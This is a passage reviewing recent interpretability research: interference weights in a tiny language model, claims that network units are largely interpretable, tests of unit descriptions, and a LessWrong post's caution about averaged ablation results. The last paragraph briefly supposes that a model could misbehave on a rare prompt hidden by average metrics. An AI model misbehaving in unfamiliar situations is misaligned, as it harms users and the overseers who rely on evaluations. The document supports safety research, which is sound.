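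Some researchers still hope to read a whole network like a computer program. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study one of the main obstacles, connections that exist only because features share too few dimensions. These connections can be large and look important although they do nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of pieces of text. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model and measured how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps or harms the predictions. Their approach applies the logic of a removal test to every connection.

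Others think the task is easier than researchers had feared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. He helped find one of the original examples, in which a feature for cars seemed to be hidden among an image network's units for dogs. He now says that the feature was not hidden there, because no later part of the network retrieves it from that combination of units.

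When Cammarata retrained the same kind of network with later improvements to its design, nearly all the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. He also gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting the positive and negative sides of each unit's activity separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

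*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more of the evidence, including tests of whether a description of a unit predicts when it will be active. This is a better test than whether the description sounds reasonable to the person who wrote it. But knowing when a unit is active does not show what the network uses it for. For example, the hidden unit in the top pneumonia network is active for older patients without asthma, but one has to remove it to learn that it adds 20 percentage points to their predicted risk.

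testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises this work but recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate how models might misbehave in unfamiliar situations. The post cites one of the project's removal tests, in which deleting the weakest 92% of unit activations increased the model's error by only 2.9%. Such an average can hide a great deal. If a deletion doubled the error on one prompt in a thousand and left the others unchanged, the average would rise by about 0.1%, even if that one prompt was the one that made the model misbehave.
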